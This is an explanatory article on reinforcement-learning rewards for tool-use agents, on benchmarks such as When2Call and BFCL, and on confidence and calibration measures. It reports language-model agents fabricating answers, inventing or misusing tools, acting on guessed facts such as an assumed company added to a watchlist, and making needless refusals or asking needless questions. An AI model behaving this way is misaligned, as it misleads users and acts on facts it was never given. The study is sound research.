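# Uncertainty-aware rewards for tool-use agents, and whether outcome rewards erode confidence separation

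## How tool-use agents act and how they are trained

A tool-use agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as searching the web, running code or calling a function, and reads the result before choosing again. At each step it can also answer, ask the user for missing information, or say that it cannot help. Developers often improve these agents with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training makes the attempts that earn a high reward more likely. In the simplest setup, the reward depends only on whether the final result was right.

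Research on uncertainty-aware rewards starts from a worry about rewards that depend only on whether the agent was right. These rewards ignore how sure the agent was, and training on them may leave it about as sure of its wrong decisions as of its right ones. An uncertainty-aware reward adds a measure of the agent's uncertainty to the score. Most of the experiments use open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, so the results may not carry over to the largest systems. Judging the worry or the remedies requires knowing what an agent does at each decision and what a reward changes in the agent.

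### One task through the loop

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model a short set of instructions and one tool, a search engine. The model reasons inside one pair of tags and, if it lacks some knowledge, writes a query inside a second pair. When the surrounding software detects the closing query tag, it pauses the model, runs the search and adds the results to the text. The model then continues writing, and once it needs no more information, it writes its answer inside another pair of tags, which ends the loop. If a passage contains neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts a line asking the model to rethink. A fixed limit on the number of actions keeps the loop from running forever.

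*Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same code and prints a complete example. The agent must answer who will take the throne after the queen dies, using a search engine that covers a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. It first searches for the question as worded and gets three passages, from articles on the succession to the British throne, the monarchy and the demise of the Crown. It writes that the heir apparent will succeed and that it must now find out who that is. It then searches for "heir apparent for Queen Elizabeth II", gets three more passages and answers that it is Charles, Prince of Wales. In another example, which asks which Indian sea yields pearls, the agent runs four nearly identical searches, uses up its budget and never answers.

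Each decision by the agent is a turn, so the throne example has three turns, and the whole sequence is an episode, or trajectory. The state is the information the agent has at a given turn. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the history so far together with the available tools and their descriptions. That history includes the agent's own earlier words, so errors along an episode are correlated, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. For example, a bad first query affects every later turn. The policy is the rule that maps a state to an action. Here it is the language model with its current weights, and training changes the policy by changing the weights.

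The model does not produce an action in one stroke. It writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole action y in state s is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y | s) = p(y₁ | s) × p(y₂ | s, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | s, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The probability of an action is the product of its token probabilities, so an action of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.36. Training algorithms use the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The token probabilities also give the perplexity, which is one measure of the model's confidence, alongside any confidence it states in words.

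### What the reward can pay for

An outcome reward depends only on the end of the episode. Jin and colleagues used the simplest version, which gives 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The throne episode earns 1 and the pearl episode 0, however good or bad the searches were. Such a reward is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it needs a task with a checkable answer, and many requests to an assistant don't have one.

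A checklist reward breaks the desired behavior into yes-or-no items. In *CM2*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the items from recorded dialogues. One item, from a conversation about buying a van on a $500 budget, passes if the assistant proposes a cheaper option when the price exceeds the budget, instead of going on to write a caption. It has a weight of 0.2 and counts only after another item has passed. A judge model checks the items as the episode proceeds. The weights within one turn, meaning everything between two user messages, add up to 1, so a turn that satisfies items worth 0.5 and 0.3 but misses one worth 0.2 scores 0.8. The episode's reward is the average score of its turns.

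A turn-level reward scores each decision separately. In one of Wei and colleagues' experiments, a judge model is given the correct answer and scores each search turn. It adds 0.3 if the retrieved text helps toward that answer, and subtracts 0.1 for every search made so far, including the current one. It also adds 0.1 for correct tags or subtracts 0.2 for faulty ones. A first search with correct tags that finds nothing useful therefore scores 0, and a second search with correct tags that finds something useful scores 0.2.

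Rewards can also cover format, as in that scheme, by checking that tags are in the right order or that the software can parse a tool call. A format reward doesn't depend on whether the agent was right, and not all training methods include one. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a common rule that takes the smaller of the accuracy and format scores, so a correct answer in a broken format gets no credit for being correct. Jin and colleagues left out the format reward because their model already followed the required structure. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) also leaves it out, on the grounds that format rewards can hinder exploration.

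### GRPO, step by step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The established algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate how much reward an unfinished text will receive. GRPO omits that network and compares the model's attempts with one another.

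For one task, the model first makes G separate attempts from the same starting state. It draws its tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the attempts differ. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question; 8 or 16 is more usual. A checker or judge then gives each attempt i a reward Rᵢ. The trainer subtracts the mean reward of the group and divides by the group's standard deviation, which yields the attempt's advantage:

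Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

Last, the trainer adjusts the weights. It raises the probability of tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those in attempts with a negative one, with a push proportional to the advantage. Clipping limits the adjustment by removing the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set percentage in one round, often 20%. *DAPO* (2025), a refinement of GRPO, gives the example of a token with probability 0.01, which can then rise only to about 0.012. A penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model also limits the adjustment, though some teams drop this penalty.

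Groups of four are enough to see how the formula behaves.

| Rewards in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.21 | +0.94, +0.94, −0.47, −1.41 |
| 0.81, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.8025 | 0.004 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

In the second row, the lone success is 0.75 above the mean and each failure is 0.25 below it. The variance is (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. Dividing by it gives 1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. These figures use the standard deviation that divides by G, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) does. Dividing by G − 1 would shrink the first row to ±0.87 and the second to +1.5 and −0.5.

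So a rare success gets a stronger push than a common one, but the group as a whole does not necessarily move the model further. Bay and Yearick prove that with right-or-wrong rewards, and without either brake, the update equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards multiplied by a difference: the average direction that makes the correct attempts more likely, minus the same average for the incorrect ones. The standard deviation is 0.50 for an even split and 0.43 for one success in four.

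In the last row of the table, a difference of one hundredth in the reward produces the same advantages as the difference between success and failure, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. If a judge's scores vary slightly from one reading to the next, GRPO can turn that variation into full-sized advantages. Zhang and colleagues give this as a reason for using yes-or-no items, which a judge model answers more consistently than it assigns numerical scores.

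### Groups with equal rewards

When all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, for example because they all succeed or all fail, each reward equals the group mean. The numerator of every advantage is then zero, so the group contributes nothing to the update.

Groups of attempts often give no signal because all the attempts succeed or all fail. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, this happens in a group of G attempts with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a task that the model solves 90% of the time, the probability is 66% with groups of four. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems for which the success rates of an 8-billion-parameter model were known. They found that 59% of groups would give no signal with four attempts per problem, 44% with eight, and 17% with sixty-four. About 11% of the problems would give no signal at any group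 size, because the model had solved them in either all or none of 64 recorded attempts.

*DAPO* discards unanimous groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. Adding this step to the training of a 32-billion-parameter model, after several other changes, raised its score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50. The step helps only if sampling eventually produces a mixed group. For runs where it never does, *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook (Verma, 2026), lists the variance within groups among the first things to check when the reward stays at zero. Checklists and other graded rewards produce fewer exact ties, but they introduce the amplified noise just described.

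### One advantage for the whole episode

In standard GRPO, every token that the agent wrote in an episode receives the same advantage. If the throne episode earns a higher reward than its group's average, training makes both searches and the answer more likely, whether or not the first search was useful. The episode's text also includes the search results, which the agent did not write, and Jin and colleagues exclude them from the update.

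Whether this bluntness does harm depends on the set-up. Wei and colleagues compared three reward arrangements on a 7-billion-parameter model that could search Wikipedia once before answering. Trained on the outcome reward alone, the model made no successful tool calls and got no answers right, compared with 5% right before training. Adding rewards for tool use and format into one total for the episode raised accuracy to 33%, and crediting each turn with its own reward raised it to 50%. However, Jin and colleagues had successfully trained search agents on the outcome reward alone, with an average gain of 41% over their retrieval baselines for a 7-billion-parameter model. When Wei and colleagues used PPO on seven question-answering datasets, the outcome reward reached an average accuracy of 43.2%, close to the 44.7% for turn-level rewards.

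Giving credit for individual steps rather than whole episodes also has drawbacks. Wei and colleagues' version of GRPO branches into G new attempts at every turn but the last, so with G = 4 and four turns it needs 64 episodes, which must all have the same number of turns. Zhang and colleagues found that rewarding single decisions in an 8-billion-parameter model sped up early learning but then led to an earlier and worse collapse than giving one reward per episode. They attribute this to noise from the simulated tools and the judge. That is plausible, though Wei and colleagues' PPO runs also relied on a judge model and stayed stable.

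### The reward is only a number

*DeepSeekMath* writes the update of GRPO and several related methods in one common form. Leaving out averages, each token contributes

coefficient × ∇ log π(token | everything before it)

where ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the weights so that the token becomes more probable. The reward appears in the coefficient and nowhere else. By the time the trainer computes the gradient, the reward is a fixed number, and no gradient flows back through whatever produced it. The source might be a string comparison, a judge model or a person with a scoresheet; if the numbers are the same, so is the update. (The penalty for drifting from the reference copy does have a gradient of its own, because GRPO adds it to the training objective separately from the reward.)

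The reward that Zhou and colleagues propose uses the agent's own probabilities. Suppose a reward of this kind includes a bonus that grows as the model becomes less sure of a wrong answer. GRPO raises the probability of the tokens in attempts whose reward is above their group's mean, rather than adjusting the weights to lower that certainty directly. If every attempt in the group receives the same bonus, it cancels when the trainer subtracts the mean.

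## Unsupported tool calls and made-up answers

Rewarding an agent for right decisions requires first defining which decisions are right. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025), a benchmark for tool-use agents, sorts an agent's possible next moves into four kinds: answering directly, calling a tool, asking the user for missing information, or saying that it cannot meet the request.

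An assistant might have only one tool, which looks up student records by ID number. If the user asks for a record and gives the ID, the assistant should call the tool. If the user gives no ID, the assistant should ask for one. If the user wants the student's grades, which the tool does not cover, the assistant should say that it cannot help. If the user wants a plainer wording of a record already on the screen, the assistant should answer without calling the tool.

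### The two failures

Zhou and colleagues turn this into a formal definition. Write a for the action the agent takes and a* for the right one. A decision fails if either of these holds:

- a = call a tool, while a* is any of the other three actions (an unsupported tool call)
- a = answer directly, while a* = call a tool (a false direct answer)

Laying out every combination shows what the definition covers.

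| Right action | Agent answers | Agent calls a tool | Agent asks | Agent says it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | correct | needless call | needless question | needless refusal |
| Call a tool | false direct answer | correct | needless question | needless refusal |
| Ask | answer resting on a guess | unsupported call | correct | premature refusal |
| Say it cannot | made-up answer | unsupported call | pointless question | correct |

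The formula picks out four of the twelve wrong cells: the three errors in the tool column and the false direct answer. This is slightly too broad, since it puts a needless lookup in the same class as a call built on an invented fact, and slightly too narrow, since it leaves out the agent that makes up grades because it has no tool for finding them. Ross and colleagues count that case. Every question in their benchmark needs a tool, so they treat any direct answer as made up, whether or not the agent has the right tool. Their reading is more useful because the user gets a fabrication either way.

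Several other tool-call errors look similar to unsupported calls. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) lists five errors: calling a function that does not exist, calling one that does not suit the request, giving invalid arguments, omitting required arguments, and bypassing the tool by writing out a result as if it had run. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) also separates choosing the wrong tool from filling in its parameters badly. An agent that mistypes a digit of an ID the user supplied has made the right decision but carried it out badly. If the user never supplied the ID and the agent invents one, the call is unsupported even if the software accepts it, because the agent should have asked.

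A needless tool call involves no fabrication. Searching the web for the year of the Moon landing adds a fee and some delay, but the answer is usually still right. In an ordinary factual error, the agent reasonably answers from memory, but its memory is wrong. The boundary between this and a false direct answer depends on the model, because one model may reliably do a multiplication without a tool that another cannot.

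### How three benchmarks test the decision

Ross and colleagues built When2Call from questions in an older benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). They kept the questions that need live data, a database or a specialized tool, and had a language model write two variants of each where possible. One variant leaves out a required detail, so the agent should ask for it. The other is a related question that the tool cannot answer, so the agent should say that it cannot help. The test set has 1,295 questions where the agent should call a tool, 1,062 where it should ask for a detail, and 1,295 where it should say that it cannot help. To score an open model, the test compares the length-adjusted probabilities that the model gives to four prewritten responses. For closed models, a judge model classifies the responses they write to a subset of 300 questions.

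The following error rates come from Ross and colleagues' counts for four open models that were not trained on When2Call. The last model, xLAM, is specialized for function calling.

| Model | Calls a tool when it should ask | Calls a tool when it cannot help | Makes up an answer when it cannot help | Makes up an answer when it should call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95% | 80% | 8% | 0% |
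| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39% | 35% | 9% | 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 34% | 37% | 13% | 1% |
| xLAM 7B | 31% | 24% | 19% | 10% |

Llama calls a tool in almost every situation. The two Qwen models often ask the user for more information when it wouldn't help. Their results are nearly the same, although one model is ten times the size of the other. On questions that can't be answered with the tools provided, none of the four models picks the honest response more than 13% of the time.

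In Zhou and colleagues' tests of newer models, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 instruct model still chose a tool call on 95% of the 258 questions that come with no tools, and the 235-billion-parameter one on 83%. The smaller "thinking" models, which reason before responding, did so less often, at 41% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 15% for the 8-billion-parameter one. The ranking reverses for false direct answers, with rates of 1%, 5%, 17% and 33% in the same order, so a model can have a low rate of one error because it makes the other instead. Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model from 2025, had low rates of both, with 10% for tool calls and 6% for false direct answers. The figures also depend on the set-up. GPT-4o-mini called nonexistent tools 41% of the time in Ross and colleagues' test and 59% in Zhou and colleagues'.

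BFCL-V4, a later version of the leaderboard, has an irrelevance category in which the available functions do not fit the request. The four Qwen3 models failed it only 18% to 21% of the time, including the 30-billion-parameter model that did so badly with no tools. Ross and colleagues give two reasons why such a category is easier than theirs. The functions are often wholly unrelated to the request, and the test checks only whether the model makes a call, so a made-up answer passes. Because an agent that never called a function would get full marks, *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) sensibly pairs the irrelevance questions in its own experiments with simple ones that a tool call does solve.

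Some conversations in the multi-turn part of BFCL-V4 lack a function or a parameter that the task needs. The 4-billion-parameter thinking model completed 63.5% of the ordinary conversations but only 35% of those with a missing parameter. The 30-billion-parameter model's success rate fell from 43.5% on ordinary conversations to 10.5% on those with a missing function. These scores count failures of every kind, so the drop from the ordinary conversations is a better indicator of how well a model decides whether to call a tool than the score itself.

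ToolSandbox also runs interactive conversations, with tools that change a stored state, and includes scenarios with insufficient information. Three of the four Qwen3 models scored between 91 and 95 out of 100 on those scenarios, while the 30-billion-parameter model scored 58. These scenarios are also scored on whether the model makes a call. The 8-billion-parameter model's 95 is therefore consistent with its overall score of 60, since avoiding calls helps in these scenarios but hurts in most others.

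A smaller test isolates how much the mere presence of a tool matters. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, wrote requests that each need one particular tool out of 296, then withheld it. With no tools on offer, Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off hallucinated a tool in 4% of cases. With one irrelevant tool on offer, the rate of misusing it or inventing another was 36%. Llama 3.1 8B went from 63% to nearly 100%. (Both rates also rose when Yin and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning.)

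### How one bad decision spreads, or stays hidden

Zhou and colleagues describe a conversation in which the user wants to add a company's stock to a watchlist but doesn't name the company. The agent should ask which one, but it assumes Apple, looks up the ticker symbol and adds AAPL. Later the user specifies Zeta Corp, and the agent adds ZETA. Adding ZETA is correct, but the watchlist is still wrong because Apple remains on it.

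Every call in this episode works. The company exists, the lookup returns a valid symbol, and the software accepts the new entry, so no error message prompts the agent to reconsider. To correct the error, the agent would have to notice that it had supplied the company name itself. According to Lin and colleagues, an early error is almost impossible to locate afterward from the final output.

In another conversation, the agent must set a support ticket's priority according to the number of characters in some text files. It finds the two files in a folder called "test", but then runs the counting command on the folder's name instead of the files, so it never gets the counts. It sets the priority to 2 anyway, which happens to be right, because the files have 20 and 18 characters and neither exceeds the threshold of 20.

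The faulty count is a wrong argument, since the agent was right to count. The priority update is an unsupported call because nothing the agent knew at that point justified it, even though its content was correct. BFCL fails the episode because it also checks the middle turn. A check of the ticket alone would have passed the episode, and with files of 20 and 21 characters the same behavior would presumably have produced the wrong priority.

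A third conversation shows an error that fits neither definition. The agent needs zip codes to estimate a driving distance and asks the user for them, although it has a tool that finds them from city names. It later fails to add 30 gallons of fuel as requested, and the tank ends at 10 gallons instead of 40. The failed task began with a seemingly cautious question. Zhou and colleagues chose all three examples to show where their training method, TRUST, does better, so the examples illustrate how errors carry through a conversation, but not how often this happens.

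### Hard cases for the definition

Both definitions assume that each situation has one right action. Ross and colleagues found exceptions in their own data. For example, one question asks for a specific forecast of tree growth in Yellowstone National Park, and a vague reply that the trees will grow a moderate amount is not exactly false. They still think it is better for a model to admit that it can't answer the exact question, but they call this a more subjective judgment. Some of the benchmark's "unable to answer" responses also contain a follow-up question, so two of the four categories overlap. In a manual check, 9 of 50 questions meant to be unanswerable were flawed in some way.

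Zhou and colleagues handle such cases with rules. Their labeling model must give each selected turn exactly one action, and it may not use "ask" as a safe default. The agent should answer or act if it has enough information, and say that it cannot if no clarification would help. These rules make the labels consistent, but a reward based on the labels will sometimes penalize a reasonable alternative. A fairer scheme would allow a set of acceptable actions and count a failure only when the agent's action is not among them.

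An inexpensive tool call to double-check an answer raises a different problem. When2Call avoids it by leaving out calculations and other tasks where a tool is optional. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions about such calls: whether the model falls short of acceptable quality without the tool (need), what the score with the tool is minus the score without it (utility), and whether that gain justifies the cost (affordability).

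Suppose an agent would be right 90% of the time unaided and 99% of the time with a calculator, and that a correct answer earns a reward of 1 while each call carries a penalty of 0.01. The expected gain from calling is 0.99 − 0.90 = 0.09, well above the penalty, so the agent should call. But its unaided answer would have been right nine times out of ten, and in those cases the call will look unnecessary afterward. Whether a call is supported therefore has to depend on what the agent knew when it made the call. By that standard, the double-check is supported, but the Apple entry would be unsupported even if the user had turned out to mean Apple.

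Unnecessary tool calls can make answers worse. Wu and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, describe 500 entities with and without web search. Search improved 44% of the 350 descriptions that were poor or middling without it, but worsened 32% of the 150 that were already good. Search results can be noisy, and a model tends to use them when it has them.

The models often made poor decisions about when to search. The table compares three policies with an optimum that picks the better of the two scored outcomes for each entity.

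| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides (share searched) | Optimum (share searched) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

Llama always searched and Mistral never did, so neither varied its searching by question. Even GPT-5.5, a much stronger closed model, gained nothing from the searches it chose. The optimum is somewhat inflated because it is picked in hindsight using a judge model's scores, and taking the better of two noisy scores yields a gain even when the tool makes no difference.

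### Do models register that a call is unwarranted?

A reward based on a model's uncertainty is unlikely to help much if the model does not internally distinguish warranted tool calls from unwarranted ones. Three groups have looked for this distinction in hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes for each token and uses to calculate next-token probabilities.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built tasks of graded difficulty, from 20 + 20 to arithmetic with trillions and from the capital of France to facts about invented places. They had each model try every task without tools, and labeled a task as needing a tool if the model failed. They then trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict this label from the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They trained the probe on 900 tasks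 and tested it on 2,250 new ones.

The probe's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96 for six models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. AUROC here is the chance that a random task that needs a tool gets a higher score than a random task that doesn't, so 0.5 would be guessing. The models' behavior was much less discriminating. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, although it can solve about three quarters of the easy tasks unaided. (The paper also cites 864 calls by the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but that model solves only 37% of easy tasks alone, so many of those calls were warranted.)

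Sun and colleagues then used the probe to start each response with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool." For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, tool calls fell from 0.94 to 0.58 per task, while accuracy slipped from 89.2% to 88.5%. Using the model's stated confidence instead of the probe worked less well, with 82.4% accuracy at 0.52 calls per task, compared with 84.8% at 0.46 for the probe. But Llama 3.1 8B lost almost ten points of accuracy with the method.

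"Already know" is a strong phrase for this result, because a probe can show that the information is present in the hidden states without showing that the model can use it. The probe may also be detecting how hard a task looks. Sun and colleagues tested this by training a second probe solely to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. At a similar number of calls, it reached 82.2% accuracy, close to the original's 84.8%, and they acknowledge that they have not ruled out this explanation. On six sets of more realistic search questions, the original probe's AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.80.

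Wu and colleagues trained small neural networks on hidden states and reached a compatible result. The networks generally predicted need better than the models' own reports did, but they did not reliably predict whether a call would help. Whether a call helps is harder to predict because it depends on what the tool will return, which the model has not yet seen, while need depends only on the model and the task.

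Healy and colleagues come closest to asking whether a particular call is wrong. They trained a classifier on the last layer's hidden states at the function name, the arguments and the closing bracket of each call, to flag calls that differed from a reference. The calls came from five assistants for tasks such as loan payments and calorie needs. The classifier's accuracy was 86% for GPT-OSS-20B, 73% for Llama 3.1 8B and 74% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

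Only 17% of the Qwen model's calls were bad, so approving every call would have been right 83% of the time, more often than the classifier was. For the other two models, the classifier was more accurate than approving every call, by 10 and 16 percentage points. The classifier caught between 53% and 62% of the bad calls. Another method asked the model the same thing three times and checked whether the calls agreed. It was right about 94% of the time for all three models, but it took several times as much computation. It caught more of the bad calls than the classifier did for GPT-OSS-20B and Llama, but fewer for Qwen.

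There is therefore good evidence that models register whether a task is beyond them, but much weaker evidence that they register when a call is unsupported. Sun and colleagues' tasks always come with a suitable tool and all the necessary details, so none resembles the case of the unnamed company. Healy and colleagues' labels don't separate wrong arguments from wrong decisions, and their classifier needs the text of a call as input, so it has nothing to classify when the agent makes up an answer instead.

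## Confidence, calibration and separation

Training a probe on hidden states requires labeled tasks and access to those states. Most uncertainty-aware rewards use simpler signals, such as token probabilities or a confidence score the agent states. These signals often disagree, and one that is good by one measure can be useless by another. A claim that training damages an agent's confidence therefore means little unless we know which signal and measure were used.

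### Where a confidence number comes from

Perplexity uses the probabilities of the tokens that the model actually wrote. For an action of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n)

The minimum perplexity is 1, which occurs when every token had probability 1. An action of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a perplexity of 1.41, the same as if each token had had probability 0.71. Dividing by n reduces the effect of length on perplexity, so long actions look less uncertain merely because they are long, but Lin and colleagues warn that it does not remove the effect.

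Token entropy uses the probabilities of all the tokens that could have come next:

entropy = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every possible token v

An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a 90–10 split has 0.33. If the model draws the 10% token, the entropy is still 0.33, but that token alone has a perplexity of 10. Both measures also mix doubt about wording with doubt about facts. A model that is certain the capital of France is Paris can still spread its probability over several ways of writing it.

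Stated confidence is a number from 0 to 100 that the agent writes next to its answer or action. It works with closed models and adds only a few tokens, but it depends on the prompt, and models tend to give high, round numbers. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 commercial models for their confidence on 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range, while nearly all the numbers from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were either close to 25 or above 80. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) reports that GPT-5-nano gave almost the same confidence every time.

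Measuring confidence by agreement among samples requires running the model K times on the same question. The confidence is the share of runs that give the most common answer, so with two runs it can only be 50% or 100%. For agents, deciding what counts as agreement is also hard. Lin and colleagues point out that two different database queries may return the same result, and two identical calls may return different results if the environment changes between them.

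*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compares stated confidence with agreement between runs for three open reasoning models of 8 to 30 billion parameters on 17 sets of exam-style questions. It also tests the plain average of the two signals. For example, if two runs give the same answer and state 90% and 70% confidence, agreement is 100%, mean stated confidence is 80% and the combined score is 90%. The table gives each signal's AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones.

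| Subject | Stated, 1 run | Stated, 8 runs | Agreement, 8 runs | Combined, 2 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Other sciences | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

Two runs with both signals beat eight runs with either one alone, so the signals must carry partly different information. But the ranking of signals does not hold everywhere. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation, token probabilities ordered the items better than stated confidence did for all six models tested, and agreement came last.

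Lin and colleagues' survey of 120 papers covers further methods, such as comparing several versions of a model. It also lists five sources of uncertainty: an ambiguous request, a gap in the model's knowledge, an unreliable tool, errors that accumulate along an episode, and messages from other agents. These sources call for different responses. For example, an agent should ask the user about an ambiguous request but look up a missing fact, and a single confidence number cannot show which it should do.

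### What the number is about

Confidence in the current decision, in the final answer and in the success of the episode can differ widely at the same moment, so even a well-measured confidence in one can be a poor guide to another. In the watchlist conversation, the decision to add Zeta Corp deserved high confidence, and a final message saying that Zeta was now on the list would have been true. But the episode had already failed, because Apple was still on the list.

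Multiplying the confidence of the separate decisions does not generally give the confidence for the episode. Lin and colleagues prove this with an agent that takes two steps, each of which succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 50% in each is perfectly calibrated. The product is 25%. If the same coin toss decides both steps, the episode succeeds 50% of the time. If one step needs heads and the other tails, it never succeeds. In general, for steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ,

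P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The effect was measured in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 agent. A step counted as wrong if it increased the distance to the goal. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicts that 49% of episodes will complete those steps without a wrong one, but 62% did. The prediction is too low because successful steps tend to occur in the same episodes.

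The agents' own confidence estimates add a larger error in the other direction. When Lin and colleagues had a model answer chains of four questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers. The gap was 0.36 to 0.53 when the confidences were multiplied to give one estimate for the whole chain, mainly because overconfidence in each answer compounds.

### The measures

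Suppose an agent makes n decisions, of which n₁ are right and n₀ are wrong. Its confidence in decision i is cᵢ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and yᵢ is 1 if that decision is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the decisions into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. It averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin b weighted by its number of decisions n_b:

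ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |mean confidence in b − share right in b|

Dropping the bins and the absolute value leaves the signed gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. It is positive for an overconfident agent and negative for an underconfident one.

The Brier score is the average squared error, and lower is better:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

AUROC compares every right decision i with every wrong decision j. A pair scores 1 if the right decision has the higher confidence, ½ if the two are tied, and 0 otherwise:

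AUROC = (1 / (n₁n₀)) Σ Σ score(cᵢ, cⱼ)

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it also works for perplexity, with low perplexity counting as high confidence. ECE does not work for perplexity, because its formula treats each score as a probability of being right. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) makes the same point about scores built from token probabilities, which also need not be probabilities of being right.

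Mean confidence on wrong answers is the sum of cᵢ over the wrong decisions, divided by n₀. It directly measures confident mistakes, but an agent that always reports zero confidence would score perfectly, so it needs to be read alongside the mean for right answers. Overconfidence also depends on the tool. Using an overconfidence score called MCIP, *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that web search made agents more overconfident and running code made them less so. It attributes the difference to search results being noisy, while code either works or returns an error.

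The overlap of two distributions takes the share of right decisions and the share of wrong ones at each level of confidence, and adds up the smaller of the two:

overlap = Σ min(share of right decisions in b, share of wrong decisions in b)

Overlap is 100% when two distributions are identical and 0% when they have no values in common. Zhou and colleagues use it to compare the perplexities of right and wrong tool-use decisions before and after training. Unlike AUROC, overlap doesn't take into account which group has the higher values. If all the wrong decisions have a confidence of 0.5, while half the right ones have 0.2 and half have 0.8, the overlap is 0% but AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing.

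### Ten decisions, six of them right

Calibration is how closely an agent's confidence matches how often it is right, and separation is whether it gives right decisions higher confidence than wrong ones. The table shows four agents that each make ten decisions and get six right.

| Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
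| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 1 |

The agent in the first row is perfectly calibrated, since it reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. But all 24 pairs of a right and a wrong decision are ties, so its confidence doesn't help find the mistakes. The agent in the second row is badly overconfident, with a mean confidence of 0.93 and an accuracy of 0.60, but accepting only decisions with confidence above 0.92 would screen out every error. In the third row, the wrong decisions have the higher confidence, so the same rule would accept exactly those. ECE is nevertheless slightly better in the third row than in the second.

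The 0.33 in the second row is correct only if 0.90 and 0.95 fall into the same bin. If bins include their upper edge, 0.90 falls into the bin below and ECE becomes 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.39.

The Brier score prefers the useless constant in the first row to the perfect ordering in the second, because it combines both properties. If r is the share of right decisions,

Brier = miscalibration − resolution + r(1 − r)

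where resolution measures how much the success rate varies between levels of confidence. In the second row, miscalibration is 0.3255 and resolution is 0.24. In the first row both are zero, which leaves 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

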